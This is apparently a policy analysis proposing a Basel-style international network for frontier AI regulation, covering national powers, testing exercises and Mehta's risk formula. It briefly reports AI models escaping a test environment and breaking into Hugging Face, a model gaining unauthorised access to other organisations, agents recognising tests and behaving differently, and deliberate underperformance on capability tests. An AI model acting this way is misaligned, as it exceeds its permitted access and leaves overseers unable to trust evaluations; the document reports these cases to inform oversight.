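| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Instructions from the commerce secretary | Voluntary agreements | None |
| US Commerce Department | Export control law | No general right to test | Can require a licence before foreigners use a model |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | No regulatory powers under the AI law of 2025 | Voluntary | None |
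| South Korea's AI Safety Institute and science ministry | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | Voluntary for the institute; the ministry can investigate companies | Ministry can order corrections and fine up to 30 million won |
| Singapore's AI Safety Institute | No statute of its own | Voluntary | None |
| California | SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Public safety plans and incident reports, but no right to test | Civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation |

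South Korea's law requires developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations to assess and reduce the risks, and the ministry can order a company to correct a breach. But the maximum fine is only about $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any. Japan's law requires companies to cooperate with the government but carries no penalties.

California's SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use only inside the company, which few other laws mention. New York has passed its own frontier-model rules. These powers may not last, because a draft federal law released in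 June would temporarily override some state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

### The European Union's new powers

The EU's AI Act has placed duties on the makers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) lists the main powers now available to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for this work: obtaining documents (Article 91), evaluating a model (Article 92), ordering corrective measures (Article 93) and imposing fines (Article 101). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide sales, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), so a company with sales of €20 billion could have to pay €600 million.

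The Office began using its powers within weeks. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates the first formal requests to 24 August and reports that makers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable ones, had to answer extra questions. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) gives the date as 1 September and the number of companies as more than 30. The two dates may refer to two rounds of letters, or to one round and its announcement.

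Two security incidents over the summer tested the Act's reach. OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three other organisations. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

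Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office found the documents the two companies had volunteered insufficient and sent them formal requests. Legal experts disagree about whether the EU AI Act covers the incidents. One likely reason is that many of the Act's duties apply to models that a company has placed on the EU market, and the models that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test. If the sceptics are right, the AI Office has little power over a model until its developer places it on that market.

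The AI Office can demand data and inspect models much as a bank supervisor inspects a bank. It cannot remove a developer's managers, block payments to shareholders, or prevent an American company from training another model in the United States. Its reported actions against developers so far are requests for information. A fine or a recall would be a much harder test of its powers, because the US government has already threatened Britain over a milder step against Grok.

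### Britain's institute and its missing powers

Britain's AI Security Institute has tested models since 2023 without legal powers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release and attracting top technical staff despite paying less than companies do. But it relies on developers' goodwill for access, an arrangement they consider under threat. Developers have good reason to cooperate while the institute mainly helps them fix flaws, but would have less if a bad result could delay a release.

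*Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026), a report published by a committee of MPs in November, identifies ten gaps in Britain's approach. Among other things, it finds that Britain has no legal right of access to models, no controls on training and internal use, no compulsory incident reports and no power to stop a dangerous system. In October the government had proposed an addition to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). An American developer could still refuse to let British inspectors in, and Britain would then probably have to restrict the company's business in Britain or give way.

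### The United States: voluntary testing and an emergency stop

The American centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told the centre to develop guidelines for measuring AI security and to help industry write voluntary standards, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026).

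The US center for AI safety has since lost some of its independence. In November 2026, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) described it as a tiny division that had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its officials have recently had to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Foreign regulators would find it harder to rely on the center's tests if they could not read them or suspected White House influence.

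On 2 June 2026 President Trump gave the main role in testing to the security agencies instead. His order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Developers can then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval before release.

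According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the White House framework for testing AI models could miss a dangerous model if major developers decline to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or 30 days is too short to find the problem. Outsiders cannot easily judge the last two risks, because the White House finalised the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

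Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government stopped two models without a licensing law. On 12 June it imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's newest models, which barred foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality. Amazon had reported a way around the models' safeguards, and the administration thought Anthropic had not taken the warning seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

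The government did not publish the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concludes that it most likely rested on a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs an export licence for activities that may help someone build weapons of mass destruction. Officials had regularly used this power to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never so broadly.

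Anthropic added a safeguard that it said blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. It also said that researchers at the American centre had tested the old and new protections (SecurityBrief). On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again, but reserved the right to change the list at any time. The remaining controls ended on 30 June, and both models were available again the next day. OpenAI also had to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at first, at the government's request (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

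This episode shows that the US government can stop the release of a frontier model. But the government had no obvious equivalent of a bank supervisor's milder tools, such as a higher capital requirement, and it followed no published procedure. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that the government should review powerful models for security, but objects that developers cannot predict which models it will restrict and cannot challenge its reasons. De Mooy proposes published thresholds, a maximum length for each review, a written explanation and a right of appeal. If a review exceeded the maximum length, the developer could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power to stop it.

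That last proposal would protect developers from indefinite delay, but it could also allow a dangerous model to be released because the testers were short of staff. A bank that applies for permission to use its own risk models usually has to wait until the supervisor is satisfied. The case for a firm deadline is stronger if the regulator can still suspend the model later. It is weaker if the developer plans to publish the model for anyone to download, since nobody can then take it back.

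In September Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner proposed a permanent regulator, an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills. A single violation lasting a year would cost up to about $91 million. That would be serious for a small developer but might be an acceptable expense for one that has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing power.

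### NAAIMES, a network without regulators

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) is the closest equivalent to a Basel Committee for AI. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. China is not a member.

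The members met in San Diego in December 2025, took the present name and made Britain the network's coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations*. The new name reflected a narrower purpose, as the network now concentrates on how to measure what AI systems can do and leaves governments to decide what to do with the results.

In February 2026 the international network of AI institutes published a list of practices for testing models that its members agree on, along with questions they have not settled. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, promises more detailed guidance later in the year. This technical work is useful, but members have not committed to putting the practices into law by a certain date, as members of the Basel Committee do with capital standards,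 and no peer reviewers check whether they have done so.

NAAIMES cannot order a developer to hand over a model, delay a release or fix a fault, just as the Basel Committee cannot give orders to a bank. But nearly every member of the Basel Committee can give banks such orders in its own jurisdiction, while most NAAIMES institutes have no such power over developers. If the institutes agreed tomorrow on a compulsory test for frontier models, only the EU could be reasonably confident of enforcing it through the body that had agreed to it.

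The American centre also takes part in the network for openly national reasons. NIST said in February that the centre would use the network to "advocate for U.S. interests" and to promote practices that reflect American values. Members of the Basel Committee often protect their own banks too, despite promising to consider more than national interests. The greater obstacle for AI is that the American centre could not speak for the people who shut down Anthropic's models in June. A foreign institute could have agreed with the centre on how to test the models and still lost access to them because of the commerce secretary's decision.

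Countries could partly remedy this by sending an official with legal powers as well as a tester. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) already includes finance ministries alongside supervisors. The United States might send an official from the Commerce Department or a future AI Safety Board. Testers might worry that this would make the talks more political, but an agreement among testers alone has little effect on a developer that doesn't want to follow it.

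### The White House Accord

According to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, the Trump administration has preferred to work with developers rather than regulate them, and the vice president stressed this when the White House launched its "Super Intelligence" accord. President Trump signed the accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards.

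The original text had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| What each company has agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up an in-house team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
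| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce how and when it will introduce technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt its own minimum standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent board committee to check its compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The controls should help keep models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways", in the words of the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They are a sensible response to the summer's incidents. Large banks also have internal risk teams, external auditors and board committees, for much the same reasons.

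But a bank's supervisor can read the auditor's findings and act on them. In Britain, a bank's auditor has a legal duty to tell the regulators about certain serious problems. Under the Accord, the companies hire the auditors and set their own minimum standards, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet every deadline in the table even if its standards were weak and its audit had barely begun.

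The Accord may still matter more than a private promise, because the US Federal Trade Commission can take action against a company that deceives consumers by breaking a public commitment. It did so with companies that had promised to follow European data rules under the "safe harbor". Vague commitments are hard to enforce this way, so the standards due in January will be more useful if the companies publish them in enough detail for outsiders to tell when a company has broken them.

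Foreign governments have no formal role in the Accord. If all six companies wrote similar standards, regulators elsewhere could adopt the best parts and make them compulsory. Those regulators would then worry, as with the developers' planned standards body, that the companies had written the first draft of the rules.

### How the Financial Stability Board came to frontier AI

Financial regulators took an interest in frontier AI because it threatened banks. In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses, alarmed central banks and finance ministries. Noonan and Hertzberg (2026) reported on 20 April, in *Global Financial Watchdog to Share Insights on Anthropic’s Mythos*, that the FSB had begun gathering information from its members about the risks.

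A month later the Financial Stability Board was reportedly planning to talk to Anthropic. It then invited AI developers in general to help financial firms understand and manage the dangers, according to *Global banking watchdog wants broad AI sector engagement* (Figueiredo and Gerace, 2026). The Board had also been consulting on how financial firms should adopt AI responsibly, and it published the responses in August.

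In his letter to the G20, dated 28 August, the Board's chair, Andrew Bailey, warned that frontier AI could change the speed, scale and cost of cyberattacks and so undermine confidence in the whole financial system. Regulation Tomorrow reports that he wanted banks to fix weaknesses faster and to be able to rebuild critical systems from "bare metal", meaning machines with no software left on them. He also went well beyond advice to banks by calling for authorities to support safe model release, although the Board supervises no AI company.

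In the same letter, Bailey also warned that the heavy investments AI companies and large cloud companies have made in one another could spread losses between markets and countries. The FSB can therefore study a frontier developer as a supplier to banks, as a source of cyber risk and as a company whose failure would hurt investors. These grounds do not give it a mandate to decide whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

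Some members of the Basel Committee have legal powers over technology suppliers. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, financial authorities can inspect suppliers that they designate as critical to the financial system and impose daily penalties on those that don't cooperate. British regulators have a similar scheme, and can restrict a designated supplier's business with financial firms if it breaks their rules. An AI developer whose models ran inside many banks could be designated under either scheme.

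This route is available sooner than a new AI treaty or regulator, and bank supervisors know how to use it, but it is narrow. A supervisor could tell banks to stop using an unsafe model. The more urgent danger in Bailey's letter, however, is that criminals will use such a model against banks. Only a regulator with power over the developer can do much about that before the model is released, and even that regulator cannot control models from developers outside its jurisdiction.

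### Which decisions would stay with companies

Under a network modelled on Basel, frontier developers would remain private companies that choose their own research, staff and prices and keep their profits. National regulators would impose conditions on decisions that could harm other people, and would step in more forcefully if a company failed to meet those conditions. The network would write the common conditions but would not rule on individual models, just as the Basel Committee does not decide whether to close a bank.

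| Decision | Position in late 2026 | Under a network like Basel | Closest parallel in banking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model | Company decides | Company decides, within agreed security and testing rules | Lending within capital limits |
| Using it inside the company | Company decides | Company decides; home regulator can inspect and restrict | Trading with the bank's own money |
| Releasing it | Company usually decides; the EU can restrict sales, and the US has used export controls | Home regulator can delay it; other members can refuse it in their own markets | Approval of a bank's internal models |
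| Shutting it down | Company decides, or a government acts case by case | Home regulator can order it under set conditions | Closing a failing bank |

Training would change least. A bank supervisor limits how much risk a bank can take relative to its capital, rather than approving each loan. An AI regulator could similarly let a developer train a larger model as long as the developer protected the model from theft and tested it at agreed stages. Only the government of the country where the developer or its data centres are based could enforce such rules during training. The network's other members would have to trust that government until the model reached their own markets.

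Regulators' powers would probably need to change most to cover internal use. Developers use new models for their own research before releasing them, and a law that applies only to products may not cover this. OpenAI had not released its agents to the public when they broke into Hugging Face. Bank supervisors examine a bank's own trading as well as what it sells to customers, because losses on either can bring it down. Aviation regulators mostly approve a design before airlines use it. On this point, AI regulators should copy bank supervisors rather than aviation regulators, since a model can do harm before anyone buys it.

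The power to delay a release would go further than most banking rules. Banks launch many products without asking permission, and developers can argue that compulsory approval would slow useful work and favour the richest companies. But supervisors insist on checking a bank's internal models before it uses them to calculate how much capital it needs, because mistakes could be very damaging. The same argument applies to the few AI models that could enable serious cyberattacks or biological attacks, but much less to others.

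A network might leave American developers with more control over releases than they have now. In June the Commerce Department decided which organisations could use Mythos 5, whereas bank supervisors don't normally give a bank a list of approved customers. With common thresholds and time limits, a developer could predict when the government would intervene. The US government might dislike this predictability because it would have less freedom to act.

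A regulator with the power to shut down a model would also need a plan for the people who depend on it. When American authorities close a bank, they usually do it over a weekend and give insured depositors access to their money by the next business day. Anthropic's customers got no warning of the shutdown in June, and De Mooy points out that universities, health systems and banks now build on such models. If more of them do, a regulator may hesitate to shut down a dangerous model, as governments hesitated to let large banks fail in 2008. Bank regulators have since made the largest banks plan for their own orderly failure. AI regulators could likewise require developers to keep an older, safer model ready for customers to switch to.

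## Whether AI risk can be written into a common standard

A regulator with the power to delay a model would still need a rule for when to do so. The Basel Committee's members argued for years about what counted as capital, but the dispute was over one number that auditors could check and supervisors could compare across banks. AI regulators have no such number. They could base a common standard on the computation used to train a model, its results in tests of dangerous abilities, the developer's safety procedures, or a mixture of these.

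### What a standard could measure

Training computation is the easiest of these to check, because a developer can estimate it before training starts. The EU and South Korea use it to decide which models fall under their stricter rules. But it measures the size of a training run rather than the danger of the result. Developers keep getting more capable models from the same amount of computation. A model can also perform better when it uses more computation to answer a question, and a training threshold doesn't count that computation. A fixed threshold also gives developers a reason to stay just below it.

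Tests of dangerous capability come closer to what regulators want to know, such as whether a model can break into a company's network. However, a low score may only mean that the testers failed to draw out the model's full ability. Tests also become too easy as models improve. The tasks behind the best-known measure of AI progress mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had to build longer ones.

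A process standard would instead require developers to assess certain risks, report incidents and let outsiders test the model. Regulators can agree on such steps without agreeing on how much risk is too much, which is why Bennett favours them for online safety. But a developer can complete every step and still release a dangerous model.

### Mehta's formula

Pranav Mehta, a researcher at MATS Research in Berkeley, proposed a mixture in July 2026 that imitates Basel's risk weights. It covers models that developers use internally, which few laws reach. Mehta's main measure estimates how much damage a model could do if it behaved badly:

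Effective Compute-at-Risk = training computation × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach each range from 0 to 1. A model scores 1 for autonomy if it can act as independently as any system in the industry, and 1 for reach if it affects as many users and other systems as the most widely deployed model does.

Two more measures accompany it. The first counts the hours that "red teams", testers who attack a model to find its faults, have spent on the model, with more weight for independent testers and those with fuller access. The second is a robustness score from 0 to 1 for how consistently the model behaves safely under attack or on long, unfamiliar tasks.

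As these measures worsen, the developer has to accept larger "buffers". Mehta's buffers are restrictions and checks, such as cutting the model off from networks, limiting its tools or ordering an independent audit. A bank's buffer is capital, which can absorb a loss that nobody foresaw, whereas a restriction helps only against the harms it blocks.

Mehta works through an invented example, Model X, which about 400 researchers use inside a large laboratory. Its developer trained it with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. It scores 0.70 for autonomy, because it has many tools and lasting memory but is not allowed to deploy code by itself. It scores 0.15 for reach, because it writes to a software pipeline that feeds the company's products. Multiplying these three numbers gives 3.15 × 10²⁵, below the strictest tier's threshold of 5 × 10²⁵.

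But the developer has only partly disclosed which tools the model can use, so the assessor also sets ranges of 0.55 to 0.85 for autonomy and 0.10 to 0.25 for reach. Mehta uses the top of each range, which gives 6.4 × 10²⁵ and puts Model X in the strictest tier. Developers can narrow the ranges by disclosing more, which gives them an incentive to do so.

The weighted hours come out as follows:

| Testers | Hours | Weight for independence | Weight for access | Weighted hours |
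|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own red team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| National AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

Model X falls well short of the 1,000 weighted hours the strictest tier requires, and its robustness score of 0.62 is below the required 0.75. Mehta would stop it from writing to the pipeline until an independent audit, restrict its network access, freeze its users and tools, and order more outside testing. The thresholds and weights are illustrative, and Mehta wants a pilot project to set the real ones.

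### How easily the result changes

Changing one estimate can move Model X into or out of the strictest tier:

| Estimates | Effective Compute-at-Risk (× 10²⁵) | Strictest tier? |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimates: autonomy 0.70, reach 0.15 | 3.15 | No |
| Autonomy raised to 0.85 | 3.83 | No |
| Reach raised to 0.25 | 5.25 | Yes |
| Both raised, as Mehta recommends | 6.38 | Yes |
| Both raised, then reach cut by 22 percent | 4.97 | No |
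| Both at the bottom of their ranges | 1.65 | No |

Reach matters more here because its range is wider relative to the best estimate. Behn and colleagues found that German banks understated their estimates of default, by 22 percent at the low end. If Model X's developer lowered the upper estimate of reach by the same percentage, from 0.25 to 0.195, the model would narrowly avoid the strictest tier.

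Shading in the banks' risk estimates was also easier to detect. Researchers could compare the estimates with the loans that later defaulted, but regulators have no similar record of harm to check a reach score against. OpenAI's agents were inside a test environment before they broke into Hugging Face, so an assessor would probably have given them a low reach score. Mehta does set a minimum reach score for highly capable models, so that they never count as harmless, even in isolation.

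Two other features of the formula could cause regulators to miss risks. Because the formula measures reach relative to the most widely deployed model, Model X's score would halve if that model doubled its reach. Model X would then leave the strictest tier without becoming any safer, unless regulators lowered the threshold. The developer could also meet the testing requirement by having its own staff do about 1,370 more hours of testing, with no additional outside testing. Mehta suggests discounting hours that repeat earlier work, which would make this harder.

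Mehta expects developers to game the measures and proposes remedies adapted from Basel. Standard tables would set out how any trained assessor should score autonomy and reach, developers would publish their own figure beside the standard one, and outside auditors could check both. The tables would probably help most, since they leave the developer less to estimate. Mehta also acknowledges that ratios and tiers could give false assurance when the underlying numbers are so uncertain, and proposes that regulators test the measures in exercises before trusting them. That is a good reason to publish the three measures for a few years before tying restrictions to them, so that regulators can find out how much two assessors disagree about the same model.

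### What happened when institutes tested the same model

NAAIMES has some evidence on such disagreements. In October and November 2024 its American, British and Singaporean members tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, on the same sets of questions. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), as NAAIMES was then called, published these scores:

| Institute | School mathematics, % correct | Reading comprehension, score out of 100 |
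|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, later corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 |

In mathematics, the American and Singaporean teams got different scores even though they had shown the model the same worked examples. When the institutes shared their code, they traced the gap to how their software picked out the model's answers and to limits on the length of its responses. Singapore's corrected score was almost the same as the American one.

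For reading comprehension, the teams deliberately wrote different instructions to see how much this affected the score. The American team spent longer refining its instructions and asked the model to reason step by step, and the model scored 9.4 points higher than in the British test. If a standard had set the threshold at 80, only the American team would have found that the model had the ability. If the ability were dangerous, the least thorough tester would report the safest model. A government that wanted to protect its own developers could therefore test less thoroughly, without falsifying anything.

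These tests had definite right answers. Later exercises looked at behaviour that is harder to mark, and members mostly divided the work instead of repeating it. Singapore, Japan and Britain led one on how well safeguards hold in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore ran two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, while Japan and Australia ran their own tests in Japanese and Mandarin. Each institute marked responses in the languages its staff knew, and a third AI model marked them too.

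The AI judge disagreed with the human markers on 18.9 percent of responses in Japanese, the highest rate for any language. On the largest set of Japanese questions, it missed 59 of the 111 answers that people found unacceptable. It often accepted answers that gave a warning and then harmful advice. In one French test, a model refused to reveal the password, "Delta012", but added that the password was not "Delta012". The judge counted this as keeping the secret.

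People in different countries can also disagree about what is harmful. One question tested whether a model would help someone infringe copyright in T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian markers pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada, so the request was lawful there. A common standard for dangers such as biological weapons would avoid most conflicts of this kind, but one for privacy or fraud would not.

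A third exercise covered agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) explains that the exercise was meant to improve testing methods rather than rank models. In *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2026), Seah, Zheng and colleagues report on the tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which Singapore led. The two models behaved safely in only about 46 and 23 percent of tasks on average. AI judges disagreed with human markers on 15 to 41 percent of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. The human markers sometimes disagreed with each other, for example over whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name.

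Britain, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran the cybersecurity part on two more models, and each varied different settings. One model did worse as the testers made its answers more random, and the other did not. The results and the summary contradict each other about which model did worse. A single compulsory setting could therefore put one developer at a disadvantage.

Faults in the test environment appeared in 13 percent of one model's failed attempts and 40 percent of the other's. The instructions for one task were to open "encrypt.txt", but the file was named "encrypt.py", and this mistake caused four of ten attempts to fail. A regulator who saw only the scores might have underestimated the models' capabilities. The institutes of Singapore and South Korea (SG AISI and KR AISI, 2026) have since studied agents that leak data during ordinary use, and they too warn that human and automated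 marking can be inconsistent.

### The first common guidance

NAAIMES completed its first full guidance in July 2026, when its members met in Seoul. The guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, is meant for outside testers. It advises them to define exactly which ability they are measuring, choose tests hard enough to reveal differences between models, and hold back some questions for the final score so that they don't tune their methods to those questions. It also advises them to repeat each test, check AI judges against human markers, and keep full records of the settings.

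Testers following this advice would probably have caught the mismatch in the mathematics scores much sooner. The gap in reading comprehension could remain, because the guidance lets testers adapt their instructions to each model when measuring the best it can do. Under the guidance, they should document each change and not tune their instructions on the questions used for the final score, but two careful teams could still write different instructions.

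The guidance covers tests that software can grade. It does not cover agents, attacks on a model's safeguards, how likely a model is to misbehave, or whether a model makes people better at doing harm. It also does not explain how to interpret results, so it gives no score at which a regulator should act. Members have not settled what a tester with little money should do first, or whether cheaper versions of a test are good enough.

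UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) identifies agents as the next priority. The same post describes a Canadian proposal that testers publish as much as they can but withhold sensitive details of tests on biological, chemical and cyber dangers. That seems right, but it would prevent outsiders from fully checking the tests that matter most.

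### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may recognise a test and act differently, whereas a loan doesn't change when a supervisor examines it. Seah and colleagues counted at least seven cases in English in which an agent seemed to notice that its surroundings were simulated. One agent created a false identity and used it to apply for a US social security number, then advised using "such simulations responsibly and ethically". It might have refused if it had thought the request was real, so the test may have made it look more dangerous than it was.

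A model may behave better when it recognises a safety test, and Mehta cites research showing that frontier models can deliberately do badly on tests of their abilities. Scores can therefore be too high or too low, so regulators can't correct them by adding a fixed margin to each one. Mehta's robustness score is especially vulnerable, since a model that recognised every test and always behaved well in them would get full marks.

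NAAIMES tells testers to report any case in which a model mentions that it is being tested. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and the network considers it an open question how to measure this. More realistic tasks would help. Regulators could also ask for a comparison of a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in the developer's internal work. A large difference would give reason to distrust the test results, though it might not show which way they were wrong.

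### Standards that take years and models that take months

METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete in 50% of attempts, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that this length doubled every four months on METR's original chart. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added much longer tasks in November, and some abilities were still improving exponentially (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). The table applies the four-month doubling rate to the time that standard-setters have taken.

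| Step | Time | Growth in task length if it doubles every four months |
|---|---|---|
| The Basel Committee's usual comment period | 90 days | 1.7 times |
| Waiting for an annual revision | 1 year | 8 times |
| NAAIMES, from its founding to its first full guidance | 20 months | 32 times |
| Basel III, from the collapse of Lehman Brothers to agreement | 2 years | 64 times |
| Basel II, from the start of work to publication | 5 years | About 33,000 times |

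The last figure illustrates how badly the timetables fit. It is not a forecast, since the rate may well change. Even if task length doubled half as fast, it would grow about 180-fold in five years, and members would need more time after that to apply a standard.

Critics have questioned what METR's measure means. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent under different assumptions, but that the task lengths themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections based on METR's chart with data on AI's performance in real work at two developers. He put the projections at 33 times the task length found at OpenAI and 41 times that found at Google. Models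 also remain weaker at work that requires judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests, its staff found none of the results useful, Newsroom America reports.

These are good reasons not to write a task length into a standard, but much weaker reasons for a five-year timetable, because a developer can release several generations of models in that time.

Supporters of a network can reply that a standard need not contain a number that goes out of date. A rule could require developers to use the hardest available tests for cyberattacks and let outsiders repeat them, and it could stay the same while the tests changed. Basel offers some support for this, because the Committee has kept its basic 8 percent minimum capital ratio since 1988 while repeatedly rewriting the rules for calculating it.

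Scheduled revisions also help, but an annual revision alone would be too slow. Mehta proposes reviewing the reporting form at least once a year and adding an emergency procedure for new dangers. The buffers would also tighten when AI capabilities across the industry rose unusually fast over weeks or a few quarters, and a worrying test result could tighten them immediately.

A process standard must still specify what happens when a test finds something dangerous. If each regulator decides alone, some will be lenient with their own developers, as some bank supervisors were with banks' internal models. If the network decides in advance, it needs thresholds, which will go out of date. Members could agree on the procedure and the consequences, and let their testing institutes update the tests and thresholds every few months. This would give technical staff a lot of influence, and their decisions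 might be hard to reverse, as those of the Basel Committee's working groups were. A short period for objections, perhaps two weeks, would let members challenge a bad change without delaying the others.

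## Who would sit in the network and to whom it would answer

Technical staff who updated a common AI test every few months would affect many countries besides their own. People in countries outside the network would use the same models, but their governments would have no chance to object to the updates. The Basel Committee had this problem for most of its history, when supervisors from about a dozen rich countries wrote standards that much of the world adopted.

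### How the Basel Committee admitted China, India and Brazil

The Committee began with twelve countries and added only Spain before the financial crisis. Non-members including China, Chile, Mexico and Russia helped draft its general principles for supervising banks in 1997, but only members decided the capital rules.

The financial crisis made the Basel Committee's small membership hard to defend, because many of the worst failures were in countries whose supervisors had written the rules. In November 2008 the G20 leaders asked financial standard-setters to review their membership. In March 2009 the Committee invited Australia, Brazil, China, India, Mexico, Russia and South Korea to join. In June it invited the remaining G20 countries, Hong Kong and Singapore. The two rounds increased its membership from 13 jurisdictions to 27.

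The new members seem to have changed the standards only a little. They had just joined when the Committee proposed Basel III in December 2009. One provision did suit some of them. A few countries have too few government bonds for all their banks to meet the 30-day liquidity rule, so the Committee let those banks count a credit line from their central bank instead. Australia and South Africa both used this option.

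China won a clearer concession in 2015 from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which it had also joined in 2009. The Board wanted the world's largest banks to issue debt that would absorb losses if they failed. Most had to start complying in 2019, but banks based in emerging economies had until 2025. The only emerging-economy banks on the Board's list at the time were four from China.

Membership in the Basel Committee may have done more for compliance. Reviewers graded China's capital rules compliant in 2013, and China began applying the last part of Basel III in January 2024, a year before the EU. India joined the Committee at the same time as China but has been much slower, so membership doesn't guarantee compliance.

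A larger committee should find it harder to agree, since any member can block a standard. If each member independently had a 5 percent chance of objecting to a proposal, a committee of 13 would pass about half of its proposals and a committee of 27 about a quarter. The enlarged Committee still agreed on Basel III within 15 months, probably because the crisis had frightened everyone and the new members seldom objected.

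### Why American and Chinese bank supervisors can work together

American and Chinese supervisors have stayed on the Committee together through years of disputes over tariffs and technology. A large bank failure in either country could cause losses in the other. Supervisors can also discuss a capital formula without giving away secrets.

Chinese banks also had something to gain. In 2012 the Federal Reserve let the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China buy most of a small American bank, after deciding for the first time that China's supervision of one of its own banks was comprehensive enough.

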